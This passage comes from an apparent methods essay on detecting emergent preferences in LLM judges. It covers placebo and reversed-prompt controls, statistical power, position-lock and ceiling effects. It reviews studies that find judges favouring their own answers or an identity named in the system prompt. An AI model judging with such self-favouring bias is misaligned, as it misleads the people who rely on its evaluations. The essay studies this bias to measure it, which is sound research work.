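This check is more useful if it covers faint differences as well as obvious ones. Usami and colleagues wrote answers that met between zero and five items on a checklist, with each better answer meeting every item the worse one did and more. Llama-3.1-8B always picked the better answer when the two differed by five items. When they differed by one, it picked the better answer only 61% of the time, while Qwen2.5-32B did so 94% of the time. A researcher studying ornate prose could similarly write slightly ornate and heavily ornate versions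 of some passages.

### Four prompts

All four prompts begin "Here are two passages. Which one do you prefer?" and end "Answer A or B." Only the sentence in between differs.

| Prompt | Added sentence | Rival explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding | "Reward ornate prose." | The judge doesn't respond to instructions about the trait |
| Neutral | None | The preference comes from an instruction |
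| Reversed | "Reward prose that is not ornate." | The word "ornate" moves the judge, whatever the instruction |
| Placebo | "Reward correct spelling." | Any added instruction would move the judge as much |

The reversed prompt keeps the word "ornate" because Kim and Choi's results suggest that naming a trait may have its own effect. If only the word mattered, the rewarding and reversed prompts would shift the win rate in the same direction. A weak judge might produce the same pattern by overlooking the "not", so a second wording, such as "Reward plain prose", helps to distinguish that failure from an effect of the word.

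The placebo prompt controls for the neutral prompt being shorter and giving the judge less to do, since any extra instruction might make a judge read more carefully or rely less on position. The placebo's added sentence gives no reason to pick either passage because both are free of spelling mistakes. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, also use a placebo to study whether a persona's declared values change a model's choices. They compare the persona with an irrelevant preamble instead of a bare prompt because "any preamble perturbs the base distribution". *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) varies the narrator's voice in a game and treats the resulting effect as only a hypothesis until it has been tested against a placebo with the same structure but unrelated content.

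A placebo instruction can fail in two ways. The trait it names may be related to ornate prose, as it would be with "Reward a rich vocabulary". Or a judge instructed to look for spelling mistakes may find none and choose by position, which would pull the win rate toward 50% even if the judge prefers ornate prose. Keeping the question about preference in the placebo prompt makes the second problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

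### Orders, wordings and judges

The judge should see each pair in both orders to exclude position bias, and each of the four prompts needs several wordings, perhaps five, to exclude an effect of phrasing. The wordings should match across the four prompts, so that one set of four asks which passage the judge prefers and another asks which is better. Each set then gives its own estimate of the instruction's effect. Repeating one wording many times can't replace this, because, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, repeats of a fixed prompt measure only the randomness in the model's sampling. The paper also shows that three phrasings are too few for a precise estimate of how much phrasing matters.

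Using several judges, preferably from different developers, tests whether a preference is peculiar to one model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the severity of 12 judges of school essays spanned 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A strict judge is presumably strict with both texts in a pair, though, so its severity should hardly affect a direct choice between them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains more generally that a constant bias cancels in a comparison but a bias specific to one group doesn't.

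Judges can also lean in opposite directions. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own output 1.09 points higher than other models' output, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. These are raw differences, before the study controlled for confounds. The average over all ten judges is +0.18, which describes almost none of them well, so the researcher should report each judge separately.

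Adding a second judge may improve reliability more than adding texts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) analysed 350,000 scores from nine judges and found that, on MT-Bench, two judges with 30 questions ranked systems as reliably as one judge with 77. No number of questions was enough to reach a slightly higher reliability under the benchmark's own protocol. The paper attributes this limit to scoring answers one at a time, which is another reason to use direct comparisons.

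With 400 pairs, two orders, four prompts, five wordings and three judges, the experiment needs 48,000 calls. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues report, these calls would cost about $15 to $350.

The design produces 15 neutral win rates, one for each combination of wording and judge, and a researcher may be tempted to emphasise whichever ones are significant. Even if no judge had any preference and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one was significant at the usual 5% level. So the researcher should write down in advance which comparison is the main one, how to count ties and refusals, and which checks a judge has to pass. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which studies how writing style affects models' handling of complaints, goes further and labels every claim as confirmatory, secondary, post hoc or exploratory.

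### An example with 400 pairs

The following results are invented. They assume one judge and one wording of each prompt. To keep the arithmetic simple, they also assume that the judge picks the same text in both orders on every pair.

| Prompt | Pairs won by the ornate text | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding | 344 of 400 | 86% | 1.82 |
| Neutral | 216 of 400 | 54% | 0.16 |
| Reversed | 68 of 400 | 17% | −1.59 |
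| Placebo | 212 of 400 | 53% | 0.12 |

In the model log-odds = b + g · I, the neutral prompt gives b = 0.16 and the instruction adds g = 1.82 − 0.16 = 1.66, which multiplies the odds of picking the ornate text by about five. The 95% interval for g runs from about 1.3 to 2.0, even when the calculation ignores that both prompts used the same pairs, so the instruction clearly works.

The emergent preference is much less certain. The standard error of the neutral win rate is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 400) = 0.025, which gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 59%. Since the interval includes 50%, the experiment doesn't show an emergent preference.

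It doesn't show indifference either, because a true rate of 58% would fit the data. To claim that any preference is too small to matter, the researcher has to name a margin beforehand and show that the result lies inside it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* reports such equivalence tests. With a margin of 45% to 55%, the standard test requires the whole 90% interval to fall within the margin. Here that interval is 50% to 58%, so this result fails. Even if the judge were perfectly indifferent, the experiment would need about 860 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing.

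Detecting a true rate of 54% takes more pairs still. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the number is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46))² / 0.04² ≈ 1,220

With 400 pairs, the chance of detection is only about 36%, and the smallest preference the experiment would detect 80% of the time is about 57%. Researchers should report this minimum detectable effect alongside any null result. Many studies seem to be too small. *Ask Which, Not How Good* puts the minimum detectable difference between systems at 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, depending on the benchmark, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points.

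The bounding method says almost nothing here, because its bounds are 17% and 86%.

The rewarding and reversed results are more useful for finding an effect of the word "ornate". If that effect is m and the two instructions push equally hard in opposite directions, the log-odds are b + m + g under the rewarding prompt and b + m − g under the reversed one. Their average, b + m, is 0.12. Subtracting the neutral prompt's 0.16 gives an m of about −0.05, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.27, so the word by itself seems to have little effect. The placebo result, one point below the neutral one, gives no evidence that just any instruction changes this judge's choices.

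### Why pairs are the unit

The judge saw each of the 400 pairs twice under the neutral prompt, making 800 calls. Treating all 800 as independent would give an interval of 50.5% to 57.5%, which excludes 50%, and would lead a researcher to report an emergent preference. But in this example the second call on each pair always gave the same answer as the first, so it added no information about which texts the judge prefers. The researcher wants to know how the judge would treat other pairs, so the sample size is the number of pairs, 400.

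Real verdicts on the same pair usually agree often but not always. If each of N pairs gets m calls (a count this time, not the effect of a word) and the correlation between verdicts on the same pair is ρ, the calls are worth about

N · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With 400 pairs, ten calls for each and a correlation of 0.8, the 4,000 calls are worth about 490.

A simple way to account for this is to resample whole pairs. The researcher draws 400 pairs at random with replacement, keeps every call that belongs to each, recalculates the win rates and g, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* resamples whole complaints in this way and also runs permutation tests, which shuffle the conditions within a complaint. One of its preregistered intervals corrected too little for noise when a resample contained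 the same complaint more than once, so it is worth testing the analysis on simulated data before committing to it.

Resampling the pairs still treats the wordings as fixed. The five neutral prompts are a sample too, from all the neutral prompts that someone might have written, and a mixed model can treat them that way. For each judge, it estimates

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + π · s + u + v

Here β is the average log-odds for one of the four prompts. The position variable s is +½ if the ornate text comes first and −½ if it comes second, so π measures position bias. The term u is how far a particular pair departs from the average, and v is how far a particular wording does. The researcher assumes that the u and v values come from normal distributions and estimates the spread of those distributions instead of estimating each value separately. The β for the neutral prompt is b, and g is the β for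 the rewarding prompt minus b. The instruction will affect some pairs more than others, so the researcher should let u differ between the prompts, or the interval for g will be too narrow.

The number of wordings limits how precise the result can be. Suppose that true win rates vary between neutral wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. With five wordings and 400 pairs, the standard error of the average is √(4²/5 + 2.5²) = 3.1 points instead of 2.5, and the interval around 54% widens to about 48% to 60%. Even with a million pairs, the standard error would still be 1.8 points if there were only five wordings. Five wordings also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between wordings.

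Mixed models can fail when judges are very consistent. In the 400-pair example, the pair determines the verdict under each prompt, so the estimated spread of u would grow without limit and the fit might never converge. Resampling is safer in such cases. Even when the model works, its log-odds tend to be farther from zero than those calculated from average win rates, because they describe a typical pair rather than the average over all pairs.

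### Scores near the end of the scale

In some experiments, the judge scores each text separately. The researcher subtracts the plain texts' average score from the ornate texts' average under each prompt, then checks whether the gap changes between prompts. This is a difference-in-differences analysis. It can show a false change if scores reach the top of the scale under one prompt, because the limit can shrink the gap even when the judge's preference is the same.

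Suppose that a judge gives ornate texts 9 out of 10 and plain texts 7 under a neutral prompt. A friendlier prompt would raise every score by 2 points if the scale had no upper limit. The plain texts move to 9, but the ornate texts can only reach 10. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1, and the researcher reports that the friendlier prompt weakened the preference for ornate prose, although it made the judge more generous to both kinds of text by the same amount.

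The same problem occurs at the bottom of a scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them by comparing scores in treatment and control conditions. One judge gave the control responses an average score of 0.289. A second judge, which rarely used the lowest score of 0, gave them an average of 1.207. This left less room between control and treatment scores, and 8 of 24 effects were negative under the second judge, compared with 1 of 24 under the first. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically. The researchers treat the ranking as their finding and the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

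A judge may use much less than the full scale. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), three judges gave 10,944 marks on a scale from 0 to 10, and all of them lay between 2.5 and 6.8. An effect of 0.1 to 0.2 points is tiny on the full scale but not relative to that range. A text marked 6.5 may also be close to the highest mark a judge will give, so looking for marks of 10 won't reveal every ceiling.

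One check is to repeat the analysis without texts that score near the limit. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this to test whether a ceiling explained the downward shifts in its judges' scores. Without those texts, the average shift was still −0.227 points (interval −0.343 to −0.098), so a ceiling could not fully explain the shifts.

Another option is to calculate the result on several scales. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compares a rise in accuracy from 17% to 62% on easy test items with a rise from 57% to 66% on real data. The first rise is larger in percentage points, in log-odds and as a share of the remaining errors, but the fraction of the gain that failed to carry over depends on the scale, at 78.5%, 80.3% and 60.0% respectively. For ratings in ordered categories, *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) compares the probabilities of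 the categories instead of averaging their numbers. It also warns that splitting the ratings at one threshold, such as 8 or above, estimates only one of several possible effects.

Direct choices avoid score ceilings, but if the ornate text won all 400 pairs under the rewarding prompt, the log-odds would be infinite and the researcher could give only a lower bound for g.

### A judge that always picks one position

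With balanced orders, a judge that always chooses by position can look indifferent. These three invented judges all have a neutral win rate of 50% on 400 pairs:

| Judge | Ornate text wins in both orders | Plain text wins in both orders | First text wins in both orders | Second text wins in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes ornate prose in half the pairs and plain prose in the rest | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
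| Chooses at random | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always picks the second text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The judge that always picks the second text appears to give the most precise result. The ornate text wins exactly half the calls on every pair, so resampling the pairs gives a zero-width interval at 50%.

Won and colleagues found this behaviour, which they call position-lock, in models from 2026. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each, 20 times in each order, and measured how far each model's choices were from an even split (0 for perfectly even, 1 for unanimous). DeepSeek-V4-Flash's most common answer was the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, which gave it a score of 0.06 and made it look almost perfectly neutral. When the researchers let it reason before answering, its score rose to 0.63 and the share of locked dilemmas fell to 22%. On one dilemma, Claude Opus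 4.8 answered B in all 40 trials, so it chose each option exactly 50% of the time.

Some apparent locking happens by chance. A model that answers at random has a 41.2% chance of favouring A in 20 trials and the same chance of favouring B, so it will favour the same letter in both orders on 2 × 0.412² = 34% of dilemmas, or about 6 of the 18. Claude Opus 4.8 locked on 11, which is hard to explain by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 locked on 9, and Won and colleagues leave its case undecided. With a single call in each order, as in the 400-pair design, a model that answers at random will pick the same letter in both orders 50% of the time.

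Position-lock is a particular problem for the four-prompt design because a judge may lock under the neutral prompt, which gives it little guidance, but compare the texts when instructed what to look for. Its win rates might then be 86%, 50%, 17% and 50%, and a real preference for ornate prose would look like pure obedience. The researcher should therefore report the four counts in the table above for every prompt.

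If a judge is locked, letting it reason before answering may help, although Won and colleagues don't regard the resulting answers as its true values. They also suggest looking separately at the items on which the model isn't locked. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.17 on its locked dilemmas but 0.62 on the other seven. The unlocked items aren't a representative sample of all the items, so their win rate can't replace the overall one.

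Saving the judge's full replies guards against a false lock. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 trials, and the researchers' software recorded a stray letter from each of those replies as its answer. The dilemma looked locked until the researchers counted only replies that began with A or B.

### Texts of known quality

A judge may detect ornateness when asked about it and still choose poorly when asked which text it prefers. To check for this, the researcher can include pairs in which one text is clearly better, such as an intact passage and the same passage with its sentences shuffled, and run them under the neutral prompt. A judge that picks the intact passage 95% of the time is evidently comparing the texts. If it does so only 60% of the time, its 54% rate of choosing ornate prose may just reflect careless judging.

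Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) call such a test an anchor audit in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. Four judges scored the truthfulness of a correct and a wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions on a 1-to-5 scale. The correct answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of only 1.59 points. When the judges could also see the benchmark's correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, and the gap grew to 3.30.

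The statistics did not reveal this weakness. The researchers combined the scores in a model that allowed for each judge's severity, and the model passed the usual tests for stable estimates. Passing those tests shows that the calculation worked, not that the scores measure truthfulness. Agreement between the judges was also low, at 0.235 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

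Guerra and colleagues set the ends of their scale with scores that judges gave while they could see the correct answer, but the judges scored the experiment's own answers without seeing it. The scale was therefore calibrated on an easier task than the one it was used for. Running the anchor pairs under exactly the same neutral prompt as the rest of the experiment avoids this mismatch.

A judge that discriminates poorly between outputs should be dropped under a rule written in advance. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, two of the ten judges put at least 81% of their scores on two adjacent values, and the paper concludes that they don't discriminate well enough for its comparisons. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, showed a difference of only +0.04 between its scores for its own and others' output, which would otherwise have looked like impartiality.

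### Reading the four results together

The win rates below are invented. Their interpretations apply when the pairs are well matched, the intervals are narrow enough to tell the rates apart, and the judge passed the detection and anchor checks without always choosing the same position.

| Rewarding | Neutral | Reversed | Placebo | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 54% | 17% | 53% | The instruction accounts for the preference. A small emergent preference remains possible. |
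| 91% | 70% | 32% | 69% | The judge has an emergent preference for the trait, and the instruction adds to it. |
| 71% | 70% | 69% | 70% | The judge has an emergent preference and ignores instructions about the trait. |
| 80% | 30% | 5% | 31% | The judge dislikes the trait but obeys. The rewarding prompt alone would have suggested the opposite. |
| 51% | 50% | 49% | 50% | The judge neither favours the trait nor follows instructions about it. |
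| 78% | 52% | 76% | 53% | Naming the trait favours it, or the judge overlooks the word "not". Try a reversed prompt without a negation. |
| 85% | 52% | 50% | 51% | The judge obeys the rewarding prompt but not the reversed one. The bounding method fails for this judge. |
| 85% | 52% | 18% | 68% | The placebo prompt probably hints at the trait. Replace it and run it again. |
| 88% | 70% | 20% | 51% | The neutral prompt hints at the trait, or the placebo distracts the judge from a real preference. Try other wordings of both. |

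## Which preferences remain when the prompt does not ask for them?

None of the studies in this section ran all four prompts from the ornate-prose design, but several left the trait out of the judge's prompt or deleted the part that might have produced the preference. Some preferences hardly changed as a result, and one disappeared.

### Larger numbers, newer names and softer sounds

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried the most neutral wordings. They had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions, such as "Which name, from the pair, gets your vote?" The prompt listed the two options below the question and asked for only the chosen one, without giving the judge a role or any criteria.

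The options were 200 random numbers below 1,000, 200 common American first names, and 199 city names that Gemini 2.5 Flash made up. For each kind, each model compared about 200 pairs in both orders and under all 50 wordings, for a total of roughly 20,000 comparisons. The table gives the range of win rates across five models, or four for the cities.

| Options | Trait | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Larger | 70–79% |
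| Numbers | Prime | 60–73% |
| First names | More common among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% |
| First names | More common among babies born in 1960 | 34–42% |
| First names | Starts with a vowel | 60–76% |
| First names | Softer sounds | 53–62% |
| Cities | Softer sounds | 57–61% |
| Cities | Longer | 39–43% |

The preferences for larger numbers and for recently popular names are good examples of emergent preferences, because almost nothing in the prompts hints at either. Five of the 50 wordings contain "higher" or "greater", as in "which would score higher in your estimation?", and a judge choosing between numbers might take that as a hint to pick the larger one. But even if those five wordings had produced the larger number every time, the other 45 would still have produced it 67% to 77% of the time.

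The preference in the paper's title, for softer-sounding names, is weaker. The title refers to a well-known finding that people match the made-up word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a spiky one, and the researchers measured how many of a name's letters have bouba-like sounds. For comparison, they generated three random rankings of the names that ignored sound. In one of these, the softer-sounding name won 58% of the time, which is within the range for the real models. With only 200 names, a judge that favored some of them for reasons unrelated to sound could produce a similar figure.

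Random pairs can even suggest the wrong direction for a preference. In such pairs, multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of their comparisons with other numbers. When Blumer and colleagues built pairs that differed in this trait and as little else as possible, multiples of 10 had an advantage of 31% to 35% over an even split. They don't reconcile the two results. One possible reason is that multiples of 10 are never prime and tend to have a low sum of digits, so the judges' other preferences make them lose more often in random pairs.

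### How far a wording can change these preferences

Win rates varied across the 50 wordings. Blumer and colleagues split the variation into parts due to the wording, the pair and random noise. The wording accounted for between 1% and 20%, depending on the model and the type of option. Their figures imply a standard deviation between wordings of roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. When the options were numbers or names, Gemini 3 Flash's win rates differed between wordings no more than noise would produce. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models most sensitive to wording.

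A standard deviation of 7 points across wordings matters much more for weak preferences. If the average win rate is 75%, nearly every wording will give a result above 50%. If the average is 57%, about one wording in six will give a result below 50%, and a researcher who happened to use that wording would report the opposite preference. Blumer and colleagues found that the wording could change the direction of some preferences as well as their strength.

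The most extreme wording was "which one would you put first?" With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always chose by alphabetical order, or by numerical order when the options were numbers. The word "first" apparently turned a question about preference into a sorting task. This wording also produced the most consistent answers about numbers, so a researcher who chose a wording for its consistency would have picked the one that measured preference least. Only 0.2% of the choices failed to fit a single ranking, compared with a third when the question was which number the model would "personally fancy".

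Other effects are harder to explain. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" contains no obvious hint, but it was also an outlier, and the model's answers to it were among the least consistent. Prompts phrased as commands seemed to make the model favor whichever option came first. Questions with words about deciding or judging, such as "opt for" or "endorse", produced stronger leanings than questions about appeal or feeling. A person checking these prompts for hints would probably have passed nearly all of them.

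Gemini 2.5 Flash made up cities in themed runs and then judged them. Under essentially every wording of the judge prompt, it favoured names from mythology and the ancient world, such as Asgard and Carthage, over names based on medieval trades or chess. But the themes also differ in other ways, such as name length. "Blacksmith's Forge" is much longer than "Asgard", and longer names tended to lose, so part of the preference for mythology may be a preference for short names.

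### Style over plot

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, tested a preference much closer to ornate prose. They wrote 200 short constraints for a story, 50 each about its events, characters, setting and style. One style constraint calls for a second-person narrator, and one setting constraint places the story in a forest. Six models then chose exactly 20 constraints from the full list, which the researchers shuffled each time and showed without the category labels.

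Over 2,880 runs, the models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, setting constraints 1.28 times as often, and character constraints 0.98 times as often. A typical selection of 20 therefore had about seven constraints on style, five on setting, and four each on events and characters. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models have a latent preference for style over story content.

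The researchers tested this mainly by changing the instructions. The basic version began "You are a writer" and asked for complete narratives that met the requirements. The quality version described a highly skilled writer with "polished prose" and well-structured plots, and the creativity version described an innovative writer known for "unique characters, unusual plot structures, or experimental styles". The choice of style constraints did not differ meaningfully between the three versions, but they reported only differences of at least 10%, so a smaller shift is possible.

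The creativity version did change the choice of the other elements. Compared with the basic version, it lowered the choice of event constraints by 19% and character constraints by 29%, and raised the choice of setting constraints by 36%. This is odd because the creativity version mentions characters and plots but not settings. The models seem to have associated creativity with surreal or otherworldly places. Anyone predicting the shifts from the elements named in the prompt would have been wrong.

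Stability across these three versions does not show that the model would have the same preference under a neutral prompt. All three cast the model as a writer and came with the same request to explain why each constraint "would help write a better narrative". A model that links good writing to style may choose style in response to that request without favouring it when the prompt does not mention quality.

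In an additional experiment, Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to choose the constraints that would contribute most to narrative quality and, separately, those that would contribute most to "ease of execution". Asking about ease lowered the choice of style constraints by 11% and raised the choice of event constraints by 22%, but style remained the most popular element. The word "better" is therefore unlikely to fully explain the preference for style. However, GPT-4.1 preferred style most strongly of the six models, so it was the least likely to lose that preference.

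Style also covers several kinds of constraint, and those about tone and mood made up about 44% of style choices. The remaining style constraints were only about 1.25 times as popular as event constraints, which matches the ratio for setting constraints. The task may favour tone and mood, because the model had to pick 20 constraints for a single story and then assess whether they were compatible. A story can mix several moods more easily than it can take place both in a desert and at the pole.

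A more neutral version would drop the role and the request for a better narrative, and only ask the model to choose 20 constraints. It would still measure which ingredients a model selects for a story. A judge that selects constraints about mood might not favour moody prose when comparing two finished passages.

### A preference that vanished with one line of the prompt

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour itself or its own output, has been tested with more controls than any other preference covered here. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on it, with about 41,000 queries. Most of the experiments used word association. The model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", with instructions to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each one and not to answer randomly.

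On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched GPT with the pleasant words and Gemini with the unpleasant ones for 98% of the words. The researchers repeated the experiment with three times as many queries through OpenAI's API, where no hidden instructions precede the question. The figure fell to 53%, which did not differ significantly from chance. With Claude in place of Gemini, it fell from 90% to 51%.

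The likely cause was a line the website adds that tells the model it is ChatGPT. To test this, Lehr and colleagues put various statements about identity into the system prompt.

| System prompt | GPT-4o's choices favouring GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7% |
| You are ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| You are ChatGPT, and you should be neutral | 85.5% |
| You are ChatGPT, and you should be neutral and unbiased | 83.5% |
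| You are Gemini Flash | 0.2% |
| You are Gemini Flash, and you should be neutral | 2.3% |
| You are Gemini Flash, and you should be neutral and unbiased | 0.9% |
| You are not ChatGPT (three wordings) | 41.8%, 44.4%, 50.4% |
| You are not Gemini Flash (three wordings) | 37.8%, 77.1%, 81.6% |

Telling the model its true identity restored the preference, and telling it a false one reversed the preference. The effect also appeared with Kingo, an invented model that GPT-4o could not have learned about in training. When told that it was Kingo, GPT-4o favoured Kingo over GPT on 99.9% of the words.

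The last two rows test whether the name alone has an effect, as an animal's name did for Kim and Choi's judges. If it did, "You are not ChatGPT" should have produced almost as strong a preference for GPT as "You are ChatGPT", but none of the three wordings produced a noticeable one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, favoured Gemini over GPT on 77% to 87% of the words even when told it was not Gemini, and on 56% when told it was ChatGPT. That would fit a preference for the name "Gemini" that doesn't depend on identity, with an additional effect of identity.

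The spread of the results behind the 52.7% implies that in most conversations GPT-4o gave nearly all the pleasant words to one of the two models, rather than dividing them evenly, and that this model was GPT about half the time. Adding the identity line determined which model got them. Because the 16 words in a conversation are closer to one decision than to 16, a figure of 94% shows a very consistent choice but may not show a strong one.

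Instructions to be neutral helped little. GPT-4o still favoured its supposed identity in at least 83% of its choices, although it refused to answer 91 times out of 480 under one wording and 65 times under the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed, going from 98.9% to 97.8% and 98.7%. GPT-4o's change looks smaller than it was because its preference began close to the top of the scale. In log-odds, the instructions shifted that preference by about 1.0 and 1.2, similar to the effect of the invented instruction to reward vivid language, but an even split would have required a shift of 2.8.

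Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence against role-playing, reasoning that a model playing a role would act neutral if the role required it. Ren and colleagues' results weaken that argument. In their experiments, a description of a person also influenced the models' unrelated choices after the prompt had declared that person neutral, and this doesn't suggest that the models were deeply attached to the person. A model's failure to follow an instruction to be neutral is therefore weak evidence about why it has a preference.

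Telling GPT-4o to be neutral left most of the preference in place, but deleting the identity line removed it. A prompt that includes the line isn't neutral, even though the line doesn't ask the model to favour GPT, because it names one of the two options and ties it to the judge. In the terms used here, GPT-4o showed no emergent preference for the name "GPT". The ChatGPT website still includes the line, so people who use it still get the preference.

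The identity line also affected more realistic judgments. Lehr and colleagues asked models to rate job candidates who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, as well as security software and medical chatbots powered by different models. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it rated the safety of a chatbot powered by GPT at 4.77 out of 7 and one powered by Gemini at 4.61. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 and 5.12. In six experiments repeated with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", the estimated chance that a model would favour the option linked to its assigned identity fell only from 66.1% to 64.9%.

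### A preference that was mostly uncertainty

Most research on self-preference tests whether a judge favors its own text rather than its own name. The judge compares its answer with another model's, usually without being told who wrote which, and researchers count how often it picks its own. Because its own answer may be better, many studies look only at cases where it is worse. A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one seems biased.

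Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a problem with this. A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which answer is right. It would then often pick a wrong answer whoever had written it. To separate the two causes, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge again. Self-preference is then

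(probability of picking its own wrong answer) − (probability of picking another model's wrong answer)

with the same better answer as the alternative each time. Any general tendency of the prompt to confuse the judge affects both terms and cancels.

The researchers applied this to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have reported, leaving 10.4%. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

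| Judge and task | Picked its own worse answer | Picked another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The earlier methods counted every vote for the judge's own worse answer as bias, so a judge that tossed a coin would have scored 50%. Most of what the swap removed was this baseline, so the 89.6% does not show that self-preference is tiny. The 20 points that remain for Qwen2.5 72B are a sizeable preference. On general knowledge, the remainder grew steadily with model size, from 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 19.3 for the largest.

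The swap has three weaknesses. First, the two wrong answers only have to be worse than the same alternative, so one may still be much worse than the other. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and found similar results with more noise. Second, for open-ended tasks such as summaries, other language models determined which answer was worse. Third, if the substitute comes from a closely related model, a judge that favors the style of its whole family will favor the substitute too, so the subtraction will understate the preference.

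### A preference that survived without criteria

The swap does not show whether the criteria in a judge's prompt contribute to self-preference. They might, because a model that tends to write thorough answers will do well when the prompt rewards thoroughness, and it may also give that criterion more weight than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* by deleting the criteria.

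Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. The same eight models then ranked all the answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. The judge prompt began "You are an expert US physician." and included instructions to score the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then rank them overall.

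The researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer so that its quality would not affect the result. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average (interval 1.18 to 1.26). The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.9 places. It placed its own answers at 1.7 on average, where 1 is best, and the other seven judges placed them at 4.7.

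Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 100 of the questions with no criteria, asking only about overall quality. The average self-preference was 1.26 places (interval 1.16 to 1.36), so the criteria had not produced the preference. The interval now included zero only for Qwen3.8 27B, which had shown the weakest self-preference in the original ranking. Deleting instructions had changed the novelty judges' verdicts considerably, but here the judges chose the same answer as better under both prompts in 91.5% of pairs.

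The judges may still have favoured something other than authorship. A model that believes a certain treatment is best will recommend it in its answer and approve of it as a judge, which would count as self-preference even if the judge had no liking for its own writing. The swap by Roytburg and colleagues controls better for shared mistakes, but they used older models. Judges also ranked answers from both models in their own family 1.27 places higher, on average, than judges from other families did. This would fit a shared style or shared beliefs, although the average includes each judge's own answers. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't known which judges' rankings are closest to expert opinion.

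Adding the models' names to the answers slightly weakened the preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. This doesn't contradict the results of Lehr and colleagues, whose judges closely followed the identity stated in their prompts, because the two experiments gave the judges different information. Lehr's prompts stated which model the judge was, while Ansari's stated who had written each answer and gave the judge the role of a doctor. A judge can favor an answer for carrying its own name only if it can identify that name as its own. The preference for the text seems to require neither piece of information.

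### Presentation, length and authorship

Zhao and colleagues' experiment with displayed citations is a good test of a preference for presentation because their plain prompt didn't mention citations. GPT-5.5 usually picked the cited version even though it could have called a tie, so the result is stronger than a similar one from a forced choice. This preference is therefore emergent, though it was shown with only one prompt wording. A judge asked which answer is better might reasonably treat citations as a sign of reliability, and asking "Which do you prefer?" could give a different result.

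The evidence on length is less direct. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after controlling for the model that wrote it. The criteria included completeness, which is close to an instruction to reward length. The rankings changed little without the criteria, so some of the advantage probably remained, but the answers also differed in much more than length. Zheng and colleagues' padded lists were better matched, but their prompt pushed the judge both toward and away from long answers.

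An apparent preference for human or machine authorship can also be a preference for presentation. Ansari and colleagues describe work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), who found that judges may favour AI-generated clinical answers over human ones. The preference seemed to depend more on length and language than on whether the judge could tell who had written an answer. In one experiment, long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. To test whether authorship itself affects a judge's choices, a researcher would have to put different labels on the same text. Under a neutral prompt, the labels would be the only mention of authorship, and swapping them between the two texts in a pair would show how much they affect the choice.

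### How strong the evidence is for each preference

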